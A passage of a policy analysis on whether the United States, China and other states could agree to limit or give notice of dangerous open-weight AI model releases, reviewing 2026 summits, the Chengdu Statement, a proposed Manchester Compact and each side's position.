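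The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1963 test ban in less than two weeks, after several years of failed attempts. The talks were short partly because there were only three parties and they left out what they could not verify. A short agreement between the United States and China about notice and testing would have both advantages. A universal treaty with a capability ceiling would have many more parties and include a limit they could not verify.

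### Whether voluntary coordination would be enough

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, oppose anything like arms control. Writing in July, they wanted the talks between the US and China to be a modest exchange of technical best practices on issues such as cyber threats and weapons-related misuse. They would exclude open-source policy, export controls and access to American models. They also want each delegation to include both technical experts and senior officials, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled.

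There is a good case for starting this way, because two governments that cannot agree on how dangerous a model is will not agree on a ceiling, and engineers who compare test methods might narrow that disagreement. Unofficial talks already do some of this, and Teran considers them an effective channel between American and Chinese experts. But it is hard to discuss weapons-related misuse seriously while ignoring the models that attackers can download. MacCarthy himself has argued that enforcing safety rules on open-weight models would need cooperation with China.

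The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate on Now* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It calls the governance of open-weight models "underexplored and unusually promising" for cooperation, provided that both sides act in good faith and don't use the subject to score political points. This is plausible because neither government wants a criminal gang or a cult to have a dangerous model, and both have less to hide about models their companies publish than about military ones.

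Parallel national laws are another alternative. If China and the United States each required approval for releases above some level, the effect on attackers would be much like that of a treaty. But either country could repeal its law whenever it wanted an advantage, and each would know this about the other. How much a treaty adds depends on whether breaking it would have worse consequences for a country than repealing its own law.

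Companies' own decisions might also make binding obligations less urgent. DeepSeek and Moonshot have both announced limits on what they publish, and Teran reports that Alibaba may be moving from open models to closed ones to increase profit. If releasing weights becomes less rewarding, restraint becomes easier to sustain without a treaty. In the two-country example, if the benefit of publishing fell from 6 points to 4, a country that published alone would lose 1 point, and a credible promise might be enough. But companies that limit publication for commercial reasons could resume publishing if their commercial interests change.

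### What governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May. The Wire China noted that American media expected misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors to be one of three AI topics at the summit, though neither government had confirmed this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol for best practices, including measures to keep powerful models from non-state actors, according to The AI Track's *Trump and Xi Discuss AI Guardrails as Nvidia Chip Exports Remain Unclear*. Esposito (2026), in *When Guardrails Become the Stakes*, also sees a shared interest in this but says it is unclear whether verifiable treaties will follow.

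*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July, as the first intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI. Its aims are to promote open-source collaboration, narrow digital divides and make AI safe and accessible. The founding agreement may bind members on how to run the organisation, but none of these aims would limit the release of open-weight models, and promoting open-source collaboration encourages more releases.

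On 23 July, ministers from the 21 APEC economies, including the United States and China, adopted the Chengdu Statement (APEC, 2026). It encourages members to back open-source work that has "strong security assurance" during both development and deployment. It also acknowledges that deliberate misuse of AI is a risk and that members have different approaches to AI policy. APEC's High-Level Forum on AI (2026) repeated the sentence about open-source models the next day.

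*US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (The News International, 2026) reports that China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, called the ministers' statement the first APEC statement on AI to secure ministerial cooperation on open source. Wei Sun, a Counterpoint analyst quoted in the article, thinks the statement's phrase about security gives hesitant governments a way to test and adopt open models, and that may be the phrase's main use. The statement does not define "security assurance", so a company could argue that refusal training qualifies. And no developer can assure that a model is secure when it runs on a stranger's computer. Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3's weights four days after the ministers met.

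The September summit in Washington produced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China writes "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel could be useful after an attack with a released model, for example if American investigators wanted a Chinese developer's help, but neither text requires a warning before a release.

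In November, Trump and Xi met again at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi asked for coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, but that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific mechanism. Bessent later said the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. The agreement concerns military uses of AI and would not affect a company's release of model weights.

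Britain has the most ambitious plan. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 G20 presidency. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks; and AI should be a force for good, "kept out of the hands of bad actors".

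The announcement does not mention open weights, but two of the guardrails would be difficult to reconcile with publishing a dangerous model. Nobody can step in when a stranger's copy goes wrong, and a developer cannot keep published weights from bad actors. If the negotiators took the guardrails literally, the compact would imply a limit on open releases. They may well prefer to leave the wording vague, since the G20 includes both China and the United States. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and a worst-case test for released models would be an obvious one to include.

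| Agreement or proposal | Date in 2026 | What it offers on open models | Does it bind states to limit releases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 17 July | Promotes open-source collaboration | No |
| Chengdu Statement | 23 July | Encourages models with "strong security assurance" | No |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | September | Nothing specific | No |
| Shenzhen talks | November | Nothing specific | No |
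| Manchester Compact | Proposed on 30 November | Nothing explicit | No agreed text yet |

### The Chinese and American positions

China speaks more favourably about international rules than the United States does. In July Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, and said AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation", not one country's solo performance. China also says it wants a binding protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. Yet its companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so a limit on releases would hurt them more than anyone else.

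These positions are less contradictory than they look. International rules can promote openness as well as restrict it, and China would have a large say in any rules made in Shanghai. Zweifel-Keegan observes that China presents open models as a global public good, and that publishing weights lets it pass computing costs on to the countries that use the models. A Chinese official could sincerely support international standards while expecting them not to restrict Chinese releases. The positions would conflict only if someone proposed a limit that applied to the next Kimi or DeepSeek model.

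China would have some reason to distrust a proposal to limit the capability of open-weight models. The leading American companies sell access to closed models, so a ban on capable open ones would remove their cheapest competitors. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators claimed before the September summit that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that it would keep tightening its controls whatever happened. China could accept a limit more easily in exchange for chips or vetted access to closed models for Chinese defenders, but MacCarthy and Schonander would keep those subjects out of the talks.

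The American position has the opposite problem, because the United States cannot stop a release in Beijing by itself and rejects the kind of international rule that could. Washington has threatened Chinese developers with sanctions, but at the Shenzhen summit Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI's risks needed careful management and that Washington would resist measures that stifled its development (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026).

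The June order that cut off foreign access to Fable also makes other countries warier of American proposals. Zweifel-Keegan quotes a Politico report that the order unnerved American executives, who feared it would undercut the government's campaign to sell American AI abroad. Other governments may suspect that a treaty against dangerous releases would leave them dependent on American companies.

Neither government has proposed a duty to test models with their refusals removed and to give notice before publishing them, but such a duty would require less of both than a ceiling would. China could keep releasing open models, and the United States would not have to accept a foreign limit on what its companies build. But American companies would have to disclose some test results to a rival government, and Chinese companies would have to let foreign testers in before each major launch.
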